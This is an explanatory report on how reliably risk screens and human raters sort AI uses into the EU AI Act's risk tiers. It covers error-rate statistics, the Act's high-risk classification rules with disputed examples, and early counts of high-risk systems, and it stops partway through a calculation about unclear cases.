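# How reliably lightweight screening sorts AI uses into the right risk tiers

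## What does a risk screen decide, and how is its error rate measured?

A risk screen is a short set of questions that decides how much scrutiny a project gets before it goes ahead. Data protection officers, medical device makers and university ethics boards have used such screens for years, and companies and public bodies now use them for artificial intelligence. The person filling in the form describes what the system does, whom it affects and how much weight its output carries in a decision. The answers determine the use's risk tier, a category in a rule that sets how many duties apply. Almost no duties apply to a spam filter, while many can apply to software that ranks job applicants.

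The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides AI systems into four risk levels, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. The next covers high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Limited-risk uses mainly carry a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and everything else is minimal-risk.

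The main reason for sorting AI uses into tiers is to save effort. The Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 26* page, calls for rules that fit "the intensity and scope of the risks". *Risk levels*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and says the vast majority of applications (spam filters, product suggestions, customer service chatbots, computer games) present no particular risk. Applying the full set of duties to all of them would take up developers' and inspectors' time where little can go wrong. Published estimates of how many uses are high-risk vary, but the case for tiers always depends on correct sorting, because the lower tiers contain little that would catch a mistake.

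### Who answers, and what each answer sets off

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways a system can be high-risk under the AI Act. The system may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an outside conformity check under EU product law. Or it may fall under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The Article 6(3) filter exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a later assessment. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people.

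The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, decides the system's tier without advance approval from any authority, a practice called self-classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place the responsibility on the provider, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police products on sale. The tier depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider therefore writes the description, answers the questions about it and saves money if the answer is "low".

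Under the draft guidelines, which are not binding, a provider that markets a tool as good for almost anything cannot avoid the high-risk tier by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its own examples and sales pitch promote those uses.

A provider whose system is rated high-risk must have a risk management system, technical documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment. These duties were postponed in 2026 and now start in December 2027 for Annex III uses and in August 2028 for products. The duties that come with a low rating depend on how the provider reached it. A provider that relies on the Article 6(3) filter must write down its reasoning before launch, register the system in an EU database and give the reasoning to authorities on request. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, simplified the registration but kept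 all three duties. A provider that concludes that its system is not on the Annex III list at all need not record that conclusion.

A "high" answer brings more people to look at the system, while a "low" answer mostly ends the inquiry. When a screen sends a harmless use to full review (a false alarm), the project team is delayed and has reason to complain. When a screen passes a risky use, any harm falls on people such as job applicants or borrowers, who probably do not know that a screen existed.

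### Misclassification and gaps in the rule

A screen that "let something through" may have failed in either of two ways. One is misclassification, where the use got the wrong tier under the rule as written. For example, a vendor's software builds a profile of each job applicant and scores it. The vendor answers "low", reasoning that the software is only a preparatory tool because a recruiter makes the final choice. Under Article 6 that answer is wrong, because the filter that exempts preparatory tools does not apply to systems that profile people. This is a missed high-risk use, or a false negative in statistical terms.

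The other failure is a gap in the rule, where a use gets the right tier and still does serious harm. "Nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into fake nudes, are one example. The original Act did not ban them by name, and making images is not an Annex III use, so a provider could have answered every classification question truthfully and stayed out of the high-risk tier. In July 2026 lawmakers added a ban that applies from December. The amending regulation describes such material as sexual violence and cites "an urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition".

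Better questions or better-trained staff would not have helped with nudification apps, because the fault was in the list. To correct the list, the Act requires the Commission to review Annex III every year and allows it to add uses. The new ban also reaches further than classification by intended purpose. It covers systems whose makers never intended such images, if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the makers have no adequate safeguards in place. High-risk classification depends on what the provider says a system is for, and the Act defines foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose, so some gaps are inherent in the design.

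Misclassification and gaps require different evidence. A competent reader can detect misclassification by applying the rule again and reaching another tier, whether or not anyone was harmed. The vendor's scoring tool could run for years without a provable injury and still be a missed high-risk use, while a general chatbot could badly hurt someone without any error in the screen. Incident counts are therefore natural evidence about gaps, but they can't establish a screen's miss rate.

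### One table, several error rates

Measuring how often a screen misclassifies AI uses requires correct answers to compare it against. In diagnostic testing, the source of those answers is called the reference standard, and the term also suits AI screening. The FDA, the US medical regulator, defines it in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. *DiTA*, an article on a database of test-accuracy studies in physical therapy, notes that near-perfect standards are rare in practice. For AI uses, the reference standard could be a regulator's ruling, a court judgment or, far more often, the judgment of a panel of lawyers. The FDA accepts expert panels where nothing better exists, provided that they fix their criteria independently of the new test's results, and ideally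 before the study begins.

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 AI uses, of which 150 are high-risk by the reference standard. Its screen flags 80% of the high-risk uses and clears 90% of the others.

| | Truly high-risk | Truly low-risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen answers "high" | 120 | 85 | 205 |
| Screen answers "low" | 30 | 765 | 795 |
| All | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The measures are all fractions of this table:

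- Prevalence, the share of uses that are truly high-risk: 150 / 1,000 = 15%.
- Sensitivity, the share of truly high-risk uses that the screen catches: 120 / 150 = 80%.
- Specificity, the share of truly low-risk uses that the screen passes: 765 / 850 = 90%.
- Miss share among passes, the share of "low" answers that are wrong: 30 / 795 = 3.8%.

The screen misses 30 high-risk uses and raises 85 false alarms. Those 30 misses are 4% of the uses it passes and a fifth of all high-risk uses, so a compliance officer can truthfully report that 96% of "low-risk" answers are right while a critic truthfully reports that one high-risk use in five gets through. The officer's figure is useful for deciding whether to rely on a single "low" answer. The critic's figure measures how well the rule protects people, but it is harder to obtain because it requires knowing the total number of high-risk uses.

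The miss share also moves with prevalence even when the screen does not change at all. With *p* for prevalence,

miss share = *p* × (1 − sensitivity) / [*p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity].

Keeping sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 90%, 1,000 uses give:

| Truly high-risk | Missed uses | False alarms | Passes | Miss share among passes | "High" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
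| 50 (5%) | 10 | 95 | 865 | 1.2% | 30% |
| 150 (15%) | 30 | 85 | 795 | 3.8% | 59% |
| 250 (25%) | 50 | 75 | 725 | 6.9% | 73% |

The screen misses one in five risky uses in every row, but the share of passed uses that are risky is six times as high in the bottom row as in the top row. That share can be low simply because risky uses are rare. If 5% of uses are risky, a screen that passes every use is right 95% of the time but catches none of the risky ones.

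For the same reason, a screen's miss share on invented scenarios is a poor guide to its miss share on a real portfolio. Researchers tend to include many high-risk cases in their tests so that they have enough to measure. If half the cases are high-risk, the screen above has a miss share of 18%. Its sensitivity carries over to real portfolios better, but only if the invented cases are about as hard as real ones.

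Only truly high-risk cases count towards sensitivity, so a study with few of them gives an imprecise estimate. If a study has 20 such cases and the screen catches 16, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to 94%. Adding several hundred harmless cases would not narrow that interval.

There is usually also a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the organisation adds the instruction "if unsure, answer high", and sensitivity rises to 90% while specificity falls to 80%. At 15% prevalence, the missed uses drop from 30 to 15 and the false alarms double from 85 to 170. That is between five and six unnecessary reviews for each extra risky use caught. Statistics cannot settle whether this is worthwhile, because it depends on what a review costs and how bad a miss is.

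### Checking only the flagged uses

Rechecking only the cases a screen flagged is almost useless for measuring how many it missed, though it is the easiest test because reviewers already have those files. The resulting distortion is called verification bias, which occurs when whether a case is checked against the reference standard depends on the screen's result.

In the example, a team that re-examines the 205 flagged uses and none of the passes will confirm 120 as high-risk and clear 85. It will find no missed uses, because those are all among the passes. A naive calculation then gives a sensitivity of 120 out of 120, or 100%, and a specificity of zero, since the only low-risk uses in the data are the 85 false alarms. Re-examining all the flagged uses but only some of the passes skews both figures in the same directions. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains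 that leaving out the unverified cases inflates sensitivity and depresses specificity.

Screening is especially prone to verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* gives the example of the blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose reading exceeds a threshold, so they learn little about cancer among the men below it. In police work, two of the three studies examined in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* ran toxicology tests only on people who had already failed the officers' evaluation for drug influence.

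Researchers don't reliably notice verification bias either. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* collects several reviews of published medical studies. One found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 investigations, and another found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals. Medical researchers have studied the problem for decades, so there is no reason to expect compliance teams to do better.

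The team can correct this by also checking a random sample of the passes and weighting the results. Say it checks 80 of the 795 passes and finds about 3 missed uses. Pooling these with the flagged files gives a sensitivity of 98%, which is still far too high. Counting each sampled pass ten times, because the team drew about a tenth of them, turns the 3 missed uses into 30 and recovers the true 80%. The weighting is sound, but the estimate depends on very few cases. The corrected sensitivity would be 92% if the sample happened to contain one missed use, and 67% if it contained six. The prostate example comes from a simulation study showing that the standard corrections fail in this way when there are few false negatives. Deciding how many passes to check, and which ones, is a problem of audit sampling.

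A subtler version applies a strict standard to the flagged cases and a loose one to the rest. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 went on to angiography, the proper reference test. The study counted each of the other 74 as healthy if no sign of a clot appeared afterwards. The review warns that using the better standard only for positive results inflates both sensitivity and specificity. The equivalent for AI is to give every flagged use a legal review but count the passes as correct so long as nobody complains. A lack of complaints is also evidence about harm, not about whether the tier was right.

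### Letting the judge see the answer

The FDA's definition of a reference standard includes a condition that is easy to overlook, namely that the standard takes no account of the result of the test under evaluation. When it does, the test is partly marking its own work. The usual name is incorporation bias. (Strict usage keeps that term for a standard with the test result built in as an ingredient, and uses "review bias" for a judge who has merely seen the result.)

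In risk screening, this flaw arises from ordinary office routine. The reviewing lawyer sees "minimal risk" on a file's cover sheet and, in a borderline case, goes along with it. If reviewers in the example do this for half of the 30 missed uses, the number of officially high-risk uses falls from 150 to 135, and measured sensitivity rises from 80% to 89% even though the screen has not improved.

In medicine, hiding the screen's result can make the reference diagnosis less reliable. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the protocol for a study comparing two kinds of bowel scan, relies on a panel of experts because no single test settles the diagnosis. If the panel sees the scans, their measured accuracy may be falsely high, but without them the panel may reach the wrong diagnosis. One remedy is for the panel to reach a diagnosis without the scans, then reconsider after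 seeing them. The protocol describes this as impractical for a study of its size.

Judging AI uses is easier for a panel in one respect, since a lawyer can assign a tier without knowing what the screen answered. But the lawyer needs a description of the use, which usually comes from the same person who filled in the form. If the applicant left out that the tool also ranks candidates, a panel working from that description will make the same mistake as the screen, and the screen will look accurate. Hiding the screen's answer from the panel does not prevent this. The panel would need facts from another source, such as the technical documentation, the people who use the tool, or the tool itself.

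### Why agreement is not accuracy

Many studies avoid the search for right answers. They give the same cases to several people and report how often the answers match. Raw agreement flatters, because people who mostly answer "low" will often match by chance, so researchers use measures that correct for this. A common one is Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

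α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement among the raters and *D*ₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

In Krippendorff's worked example, two raters sort ten items into two classes and agree on six. Of their 20 judgments, 14 are "0" and 6 are "1", so two judgments drawn at random from this pool would differ 44% of the time. The raters differ on 40% of the items, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095, which is barely better than chance.

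Disagreement between raters limits how accurate they can be. When two people put the same use in different tiers and only two tiers exist, exactly one of them is wrong. Meg and Owen split on four items, so at least 4 of their 20 judgments (20%) are wrong. They may be right or wrong on all six items where they agree, so their true error rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. In general, a pair of raters' error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. Raters who agree on every item could still be wrong on all of them.

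People who answer risk screens can make the same mistakes because they often share a belief or an interest. Two product managers who both think a tool that "only recommends" cannot be high-risk will both wrongly classify CV-ranking software as not high-risk. The FDA notes that "two tests could agree and both be wrong." When a study compares a new test with something other than a reference standard, the agency tells researchers to report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity, even though the arithmetic is identical.

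Agreement is still necessary, because conclusions from human judgments can be trusted only once the judgments have been shown to be reliable, as Hayes and Krippendorff argue in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*. This applies to the reference panel as much as to the people filling in the form. If two lawyers reading the AI Act disagree on one use in five, at least a tenth of their combined judgments are wrong. A flawless screen, scored against each lawyer in turn, would then show an average error rate of at least 10%.

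## Where does the EU AI Act draw the line around high-risk uses, and which cases are disputed?

A lawyer who classifies a system under the AI Act works through Article 6 in order. The lawyer checks whether it is an AI system, meaning software that infers its outputs from data, then whether it is part of a regulated product, and then whether its purpose appears in Annex III. If it does, the lawyer checks whether the provider can use the Article 6(3) filter, which is unavailable for systems that profile people. The answers depend on a few short phrases, such as "safety component" and "preparatory task", which competent readers can interpret differently.

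The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to explain those phrases, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the legal newsletter datalawgy. The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry, notes that the deadlines for the high-risk rules moved back the same week. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version had appeared by early December.

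Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them would need to write down good reasons.

### The product route

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Annex I lists the product laws that count, such as those on medical devices.

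In its July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union redefined "safety component" because lawmakers feared that the old wording put too many systems in the high-risk tier. A component now counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience or quality control does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

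A module that adjusts the brightness of a surgical robot's screen is a safety component if a fault could black out the screen during an operation, even though the manufacturer would describe it as a convenience. The purpose test depends on what the provider writes, whereas the failure test depends on how the machine is built, so a form that asked only about purpose would not identify the module as a safety component.

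The Omnibus also changed how the product route applies. A product does not meet the third-party condition if it needs an outside check only because of a risk that cannot hurt anyone, such as harmless radio interference. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, so the maker of a factory robot with an AI safety component will find its duties in the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

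Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own compliance instead of hiring an outside assessor if it applies harmonised standards (official technical standards that carry a presumption of compliance). The manufacturer keeps that option under a high-risk rating if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover the AI Act's requirements.

### The Annex III route

Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area has its own short, exhaustive list of uses, so being used in one of these areas is not enough to make a system high-risk.

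Classification at this step depends only on whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use. The European Commission argues in the draft that having a human in the loop makes no difference, because a reviewer does not change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd for oversight to exempt a system from the tier. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) highlights the draft's warning that a provider cannot reach a low rating "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Whether anyone is using the system yet also makes no difference, since the provider has to classify it before launch.

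Some cases depend on small points of wording. Several entries cover only the assessment of natural persons (human beings, not companies), so a tool that rates a company's creditworthiness from its balance sheet is not on the high-risk list. This holds even when the lender also assesses the owner who backs the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. The law enforcement entries cover private firms only when they act on a public authority's behalf, so they don't cover an accounting firm that checks for money laundering to meet its own legal duties.

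Critical infrastructure is harder to classify because a software vendor may not know the fact that decides its product's tier. A safety component in a water network is high-risk only if a member state has identified the operator as a critical entity under a separate directive, and the operator does not have to tell its suppliers. The Commission says that vendors can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that operators can demand this in tenders without giving the reason.

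### The Article 6(3) filter

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high tier if it meets any one of four conditions. The draft guidelines contain examples on both sides of each:

| Condition | May qualify | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different decision |
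| Detecting decision patterns, or deviations from them | Comparing finished eligibility checks with earlier ones, for quality control | Deriving criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions that bear on a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

The European Commission reads all four conditions narrowly, since they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also rejects any separate test of harm, so a provider whose system meets none of them cannot gain an exemption by showing that the system turned out to be safe. A system that meets one condition may be exempt even though some risk remains.

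The Commission also wants the conditions read in light of Article 6(3)'s opening words, under which an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. This creates some tension, because a system could literally meet the "preparatory task" condition and still fail the influence test, to which the draft mostly gives priority.

The condition on improving human work depends on the word "improve", which lawmakers chose over "review". The software may polish or verify a result, but it may not change anyone's rights or legal or economic position. The condition on decision patterns allows more. The software may prompt officials to reopen a finished assessment, provided that it only compares the result with earlier ones, explains the discrepancy, and leaves a meaningful review to a person. The preamble gives the example of a tool that spots anomalies in a teacher's grading.

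None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act borrows its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgement. Customs software that rates the risk of a consignment from its route and contents is not profiling.

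Profiling rules out the filter even when the person profiled is not the one the decision is about. In one of the draft's examples, a company uses AI to check whether its recruiters deviate from past hiring patterns. That might have qualified for the filter as pattern detection, but the tool also profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics.

### What a provider that uses the filter must record

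According to the draft, the provider's written assessment before launch should cover the system's intended purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which condition exempts it and why it does not profile anyone. Authorities can overturn this assessment. The European Commission also encourages prospective buyers to check in the EU database whether a product relies on the exemption.

The Digital Omnibus removed two items that the 2024 text included in the registration form, a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system was on offer. The public entry still includes the condition that the provider relies on, so an outside researcher will be able to count exemptions by condition but not judge whether the reasoning is sound.

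The paperwork also gives providers an incentive to avoid the filter. A provider that uses it has to acknowledge in writing that its system falls under Annex III, while one that decides its system was never on the list leaves no record. A cautious lawyer advising on a borderline product would use the filter and register, but a less cautious one would do neither.

The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The exemption applies by type and model, so if one unit was lawfully on sale before the start date, the provider can keep selling identical units afterwards. A vendor that launches a CV-ranking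 tool in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could sell it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk duties.

### One shift planner, three results

Suppose a software company sells a roster tool to supermarkets. The tool learns from past till data to predict how many customers will come each hour, calculates how many cashiers are needed, and fills the shifts based on who is available and how many hours each contract allows.

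The roster tool is an AI system because it infers forecasts from data. It is not a safety component of a regulated product, so it could be high-risk only under Annex III, where the relevant area is employment. *Employment Spotlight*, a note on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, says this entry covers decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, promotion or termination; task allocation based on individual behaviour, traits or characteristics; and monitoring or evaluating performance. It applies to freelancers and platform workers as well as employees. The roster tool does none of these things in an obvious way, so the company can conclude that it falls outside Annex III and need not record why.

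A lawyer for the cashiers might argue that the rostering tool makes decisions affecting the terms of their work, because their income depends on the hours it assigns. The company would reply that the contract sets the terms and the roster only applies them. The company probably has the better argument while the tool treats everyone alike, but it could still lose. Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, describes the draft's approach to employment as broad and functional.

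The company then updates the tool to put the "best" people on the busiest shifts, scoring each cashier on scanning speed, punctuality and how often they swap shifts. The tool now allocates work based on individual behaviour, so it is on the list of high-risk uses. Could the filter still exempt it?

- Scoring staff is a value judgement, so the task is not narrow and procedural.
- The manager has not yet drawn up a roster, so there is no completed human activity to improve and no finished decision to compare with earlier ones.
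- The company's best hope is to call the tool preparatory, since the manager approves every roster. But the tool proposes a specific roster, which goes well beyond supplying background information.
- Even a good argument on any of these points would fail, because scoring people on speed and reliability is profiling.

The tool is high-risk. Its screen looks the same as before, and the manager still clicks "approve".

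In an intermediate version, the update only makes sure that someone with a pharmacy certificate covers the pharmacy counter. A certificate is arguably a personal characteristic, which would put the tool on the list. But matching certificates to counters involves no judgement about anyone, so it probably isn't profiling, and the company could claim that the tool performs only a narrow procedural task.

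| | Expected customer flow | Certificates held | Speed and punctuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product route | No | No | No |
| Annex III | Probably off the list | Arguably on it | On it |
| Profiling | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Filter | Not needed | Probably open | Closed |
| Result | Not high-risk, no record | Exempt, with a record and registration | High-risk |

If a form included the question "Does the tool make decisions about employees?", the answer would be no for all three, because the manager makes the decisions. They differ in the data about individuals and in what the tool does with it.

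The supermarket could also make the tool high-risk without the vendor's involvement. If the basic tool accepts extra data columns and the store manager uploads each cashier's sales figures so that it can favour strong sellers, the supermarket has changed the system's intended purpose. It takes on the provider's duties under Article 25, but it can only carry them out if it notices the change.

### Tools that rank for a human

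The European Commission's *Employment* page gives automated job matching and ranking as an example of a high-risk use. Vendors have a reasonable case against treating every such tool this way. The Act's preamble defines a system without material influence as one that does not affect the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision. If a recruiter opens all 40 applications, their order may not affect the decision.

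The European Commission considers a score or ranking to be a judgement on the merits already, and holds that a tool which evaluates a specific case plays a decisive part in it. In an example about software that recommends candidates, it refuses the exemption because the recommendations affect which candidates employers see and which vacancies jobseekers see. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* likewise tells employers that a tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

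The classification should depend on whether the ranking can remove someone from consideration. It can when a customer has 400 applicants and time to read 20 files. With 40 applicants it may not, but the vendor classifies the product before launch and cannot know how many files each customer will open. The Commission's reading is therefore safer for a rule that depends on intended purpose, even though it will cover some tools that change no outcomes.

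In recruitment, the argument about influence rarely decides the tier, because software that scores applicants profiles them and so cannot use the filter. Tools that arrange facts without judging people can still use it. Wilson Sonsini, a US law firm, gives the example of a system that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. A search for nurses with five years' experience probably stays exempt if it returns every match in alphabetical order, but probably does not if it sorts them by "best fit".

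Similarly, in education, Modulos, which sells AI governance software, argues that the draft in effect rules out the filter for systems that follow a learner's progress, because it presumes that they profile learners. Modulos concludes that the high-risk category is wider than Annex III's text first suggested, but accepts that many support tools stay outside it. The Commission stresses how much stays outside, saying that the exhaustive list spares most AI systems in the eight areas from needless burdens.

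### Modules and agents

A vendor could try to avoid the high-risk tier by splitting a product into parts that each look harmless, such as one module that turns CVs into a table, another that counts keywords, and a third that adds up points. The European Commission treats the modules as a single system if their combined outputs materially influence decisions about individuals, and a module then loses any exemption it could have claimed alone. The same applies to AI agents, programs that carry out chains of actions with little supervision, when their linked actions together serve a purpose the Act lists as high-risk.

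Parts of a system can stay exempt only if they are "genuinely separable" and do not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. The law firm Freshfields calls this a limited carve-out, and it may be smaller than it looks, because a part that prepares material for an assessment also feeds that assessment. For example, a CV parser may be exempt if it feeds a human recruiter, but the same parser is part of a high-risk system if it feeds a ranking module.

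The Commission has an obvious reason for this, since otherwise anyone could avoid the high-risk tier through design choices. Modulos notes that it also became harder to use the choice of architecture to under-classify systems under the product route. But a company that sells only the parser can fairly object that it doesn't control what customers connect the parser to, and that the Act is supposed to classify a product by the purpose its seller states. Under one workable reading, whoever assembles the system classifies it. It is still unclear how much the parser's maker must find out about its customers, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how duties are divided along the supply chain.

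### Maintenance software in infrastructure

Operators of roads and pipelines use AI to predict which parts will wear out. The European Commission gives conflicting signals in the draft about whether that makes the software a safety component.

Its general list of safety functions includes systems that detect the need for maintenance where skipping it could directly endanger the infrastructure and people, such as an AI system that detects whether physical parts are worn and may need replacing. A few pages later, however, predictive maintenance for roads is not high-risk, because it is one precaution among several and the road system can function without it. Predictive maintenance for gas pipelines is not high-risk either, because the existing safety systems keep working independently.

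Asking whether anything else would catch the fault might reconcile the examples, and the draft tells classifiers to consider backup systems. But a system that spots overly heavy objects on weak bridges is high-risk, although the Commission describes it as an additional safeguard that bridge managers do not need, comparable to an emergency button. Patrol robots in heating plants are outside the high-risk category because they can only detect problems, yet the list of safety functions includes detecting dangerous situations.

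Operators can argue that a wrong forecast from maintenance software leaves them no worse off than before, as long as their inspectors still make the rounds. The argument is weaker once they have cut inspections because the forecasts were good, since the software may then be the only means of detecting a crack. The definition adopted in July, after the draft came out, supports treating the software as high-risk where no backup remains, because it covers components whose failure endangers people, whatever their makers call them. It doesn't settle cases with a partial backup, where two lawyers could easily put the same tool in different tiers and both cite the draft.

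### Credit scores and fraud checks

Annex III covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Commission limits the exception to systems whose main intended purpose is fraud detection. Checks for money laundering or terrorist financing do not qualify for the exception, but they often fall outside this entry anyway because they do not usually assess creditworthiness.

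Loans and credit generally count as essential services, but premium credit cards and special loans, such as those for leisure, do not.

Lenders have a sensible argument for a broad fraud-detection exception. Fraud checks test whether an application is genuine, not whether the applicant can repay, and they benefit honest customers. The difference is harder for applicants to see, because someone the software wrongly flags as a fraudster loses the loan just as someone with a low credit score does.

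The hard case is a single model that both detects fraud and evaluates creditworthiness. An income figure that doesn't fit the applicant's spending might point to a forged payslip or to someone who is about to default. If the model's output also sets the interest rate or credit limit, the model is evaluating creditworthiness and the fraud exception should not apply. A bank could build two separate models and feed both into one automatic decision, but they might still count as a single high-risk system under the rule on split systems. The exception applies most clearly to a tool that is separate from the lending decision, but such a tool is less useful to a lender.

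### General-purpose assistants

A chatbot that can draft emails can also shortlist job applicants, though its maker may never mention recruitment. The European Commission takes the view that a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses, even unmentioned ones, if its sales material, instructions and terms present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it. This applies particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

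Providers can object that considering foreseeable uses stretches the Act's definition of intended purpose, which excludes foreseeable misuse, and could put almost any capable assistant in the high-risk tier. The argument for the Commission's position is that, otherwise, a company selling an assistant that ranks CVs on request could avoid all the high-risk duties that apply to a company selling a CV ranker, as long as it described its product in general terms.

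A provider can avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses clearly, concretely and in all its materials. The Omnibus gives it another reason to do so. When a customer turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider must help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers were not to make such a change.

If a provider effectively excludes high-risk uses from its system's intended purpose, responsibility for those uses moves to its customers. A personnel officer who pastes 60 CVs into an office assistant and asks for the best ten may have changed the assistant's intended purpose, which would make the employer the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. Because the firm hasn't bought recruitment software, nobody there has a reason to fill in a classification form.

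## How accurately do people apply the AI Act's tiers?

The first people to sort real AI systems into the Act's tiers counted high-risk systems to find out how many companies the law would burden. Their counts record what a few raters decided about a particular list of systems, usually from short descriptions, so they are not error rates. The counts are still useful for screening because they give a rough idea of how common high-risk systems are, and because the raters noted how often they couldn't decide.

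### Early counts of high-risk systems

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Two German groups then classified lists of real systems by risk while the law was still a draft.

*Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023) started from 760 entries in a government-funded database where companies and researchers describe their own AI projects. Two computer scientists and a legal scholar classified each usable entry separately, then met to settle their differences. They discarded 225 entries, mostly because the descriptions had too little detail to classify, and could not settle 21 others. Of the remaining 514, they put 160 (31%) in the high-risk tier, 39 (8%) under transparency duties only and 315 (61%) in the low tier. They found no prohibited systems, but few people would probably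 list one in a public database.

appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, did something similar for 106 systems from company departments such as purchasing, human resources and marketing. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), it rated 19 systems (18%) as high-risk and 44 (42%) as low-risk. It labelled 42 (40%) "unclear" and one, an airport security system with facial recognition, as possibly prohibited. If every unclear system turned out to be high-risk, the high-risk share would be 58%.

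The figures differ partly because the samples do. Medical devices account for 98 of the 160 high-risk projects that Hauer and colleagues counted. Without them the share falls to 62 of 416, or 15%, which is the top of the Commission's range. Only 25 of the 514 projects reached the high tier through Annex III, and the rest got there through product law. In appliedAI's sample, nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, and none of the fourteen marketing systems clearly was. A hospital supplier and an advertising agency should expect very different numbers, so neither can judge its own screen by a national average. (A later count of German startups, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, put the share at about a quarter, using a language model to do most of the sorting.)

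These early counts are also out of date because the law kept changing. appliedAI rated a tool that detects cyberattacks on an energy organisation as high-risk under the Commission's 2021 draft, but noted that it would not be high-risk under the text EU governments agreed in November 2022. It also rated a bank's money-laundering monitor as high-risk, reasoning that the software assesses whether someone has committed a crime. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines suggest that it is not high-risk.

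Neither group applied the Article 6(3) filter, which the 2021 draft did not contain. appliedAI's notes to its *Risk Classification Database* list this as a limitation. The filter would lower the high-risk share, but the uses lawmakers added to Annex III, such as emotion recognition and life and health insurance pricing, would raise it.

### What happens to an "unclear" system

A company has to choose a tier before it launches a product, so it can't leave a case "unclear" as an analyst can. In some of appliedAI's 42 unclear cases, the raters could not tell how the law applied, such as whether a "safety component" still counts as one when a backup would prevent the harm, or where recommending a task ends and allocating it begins. In others, the public description left out facts that the system's owner would know. A person filling in a form at work usually knows those facts but knows little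 about the law.

How people resolve unclear cases can matter more than how accurately they classify clear ones. Suppose half of the 42 unclear systems are truly high-risk and appliedAI classified all the clear ones correctly. Excluding the possibly prohibited system, that makes 40 high-risk systems and 65 low-risk ones.

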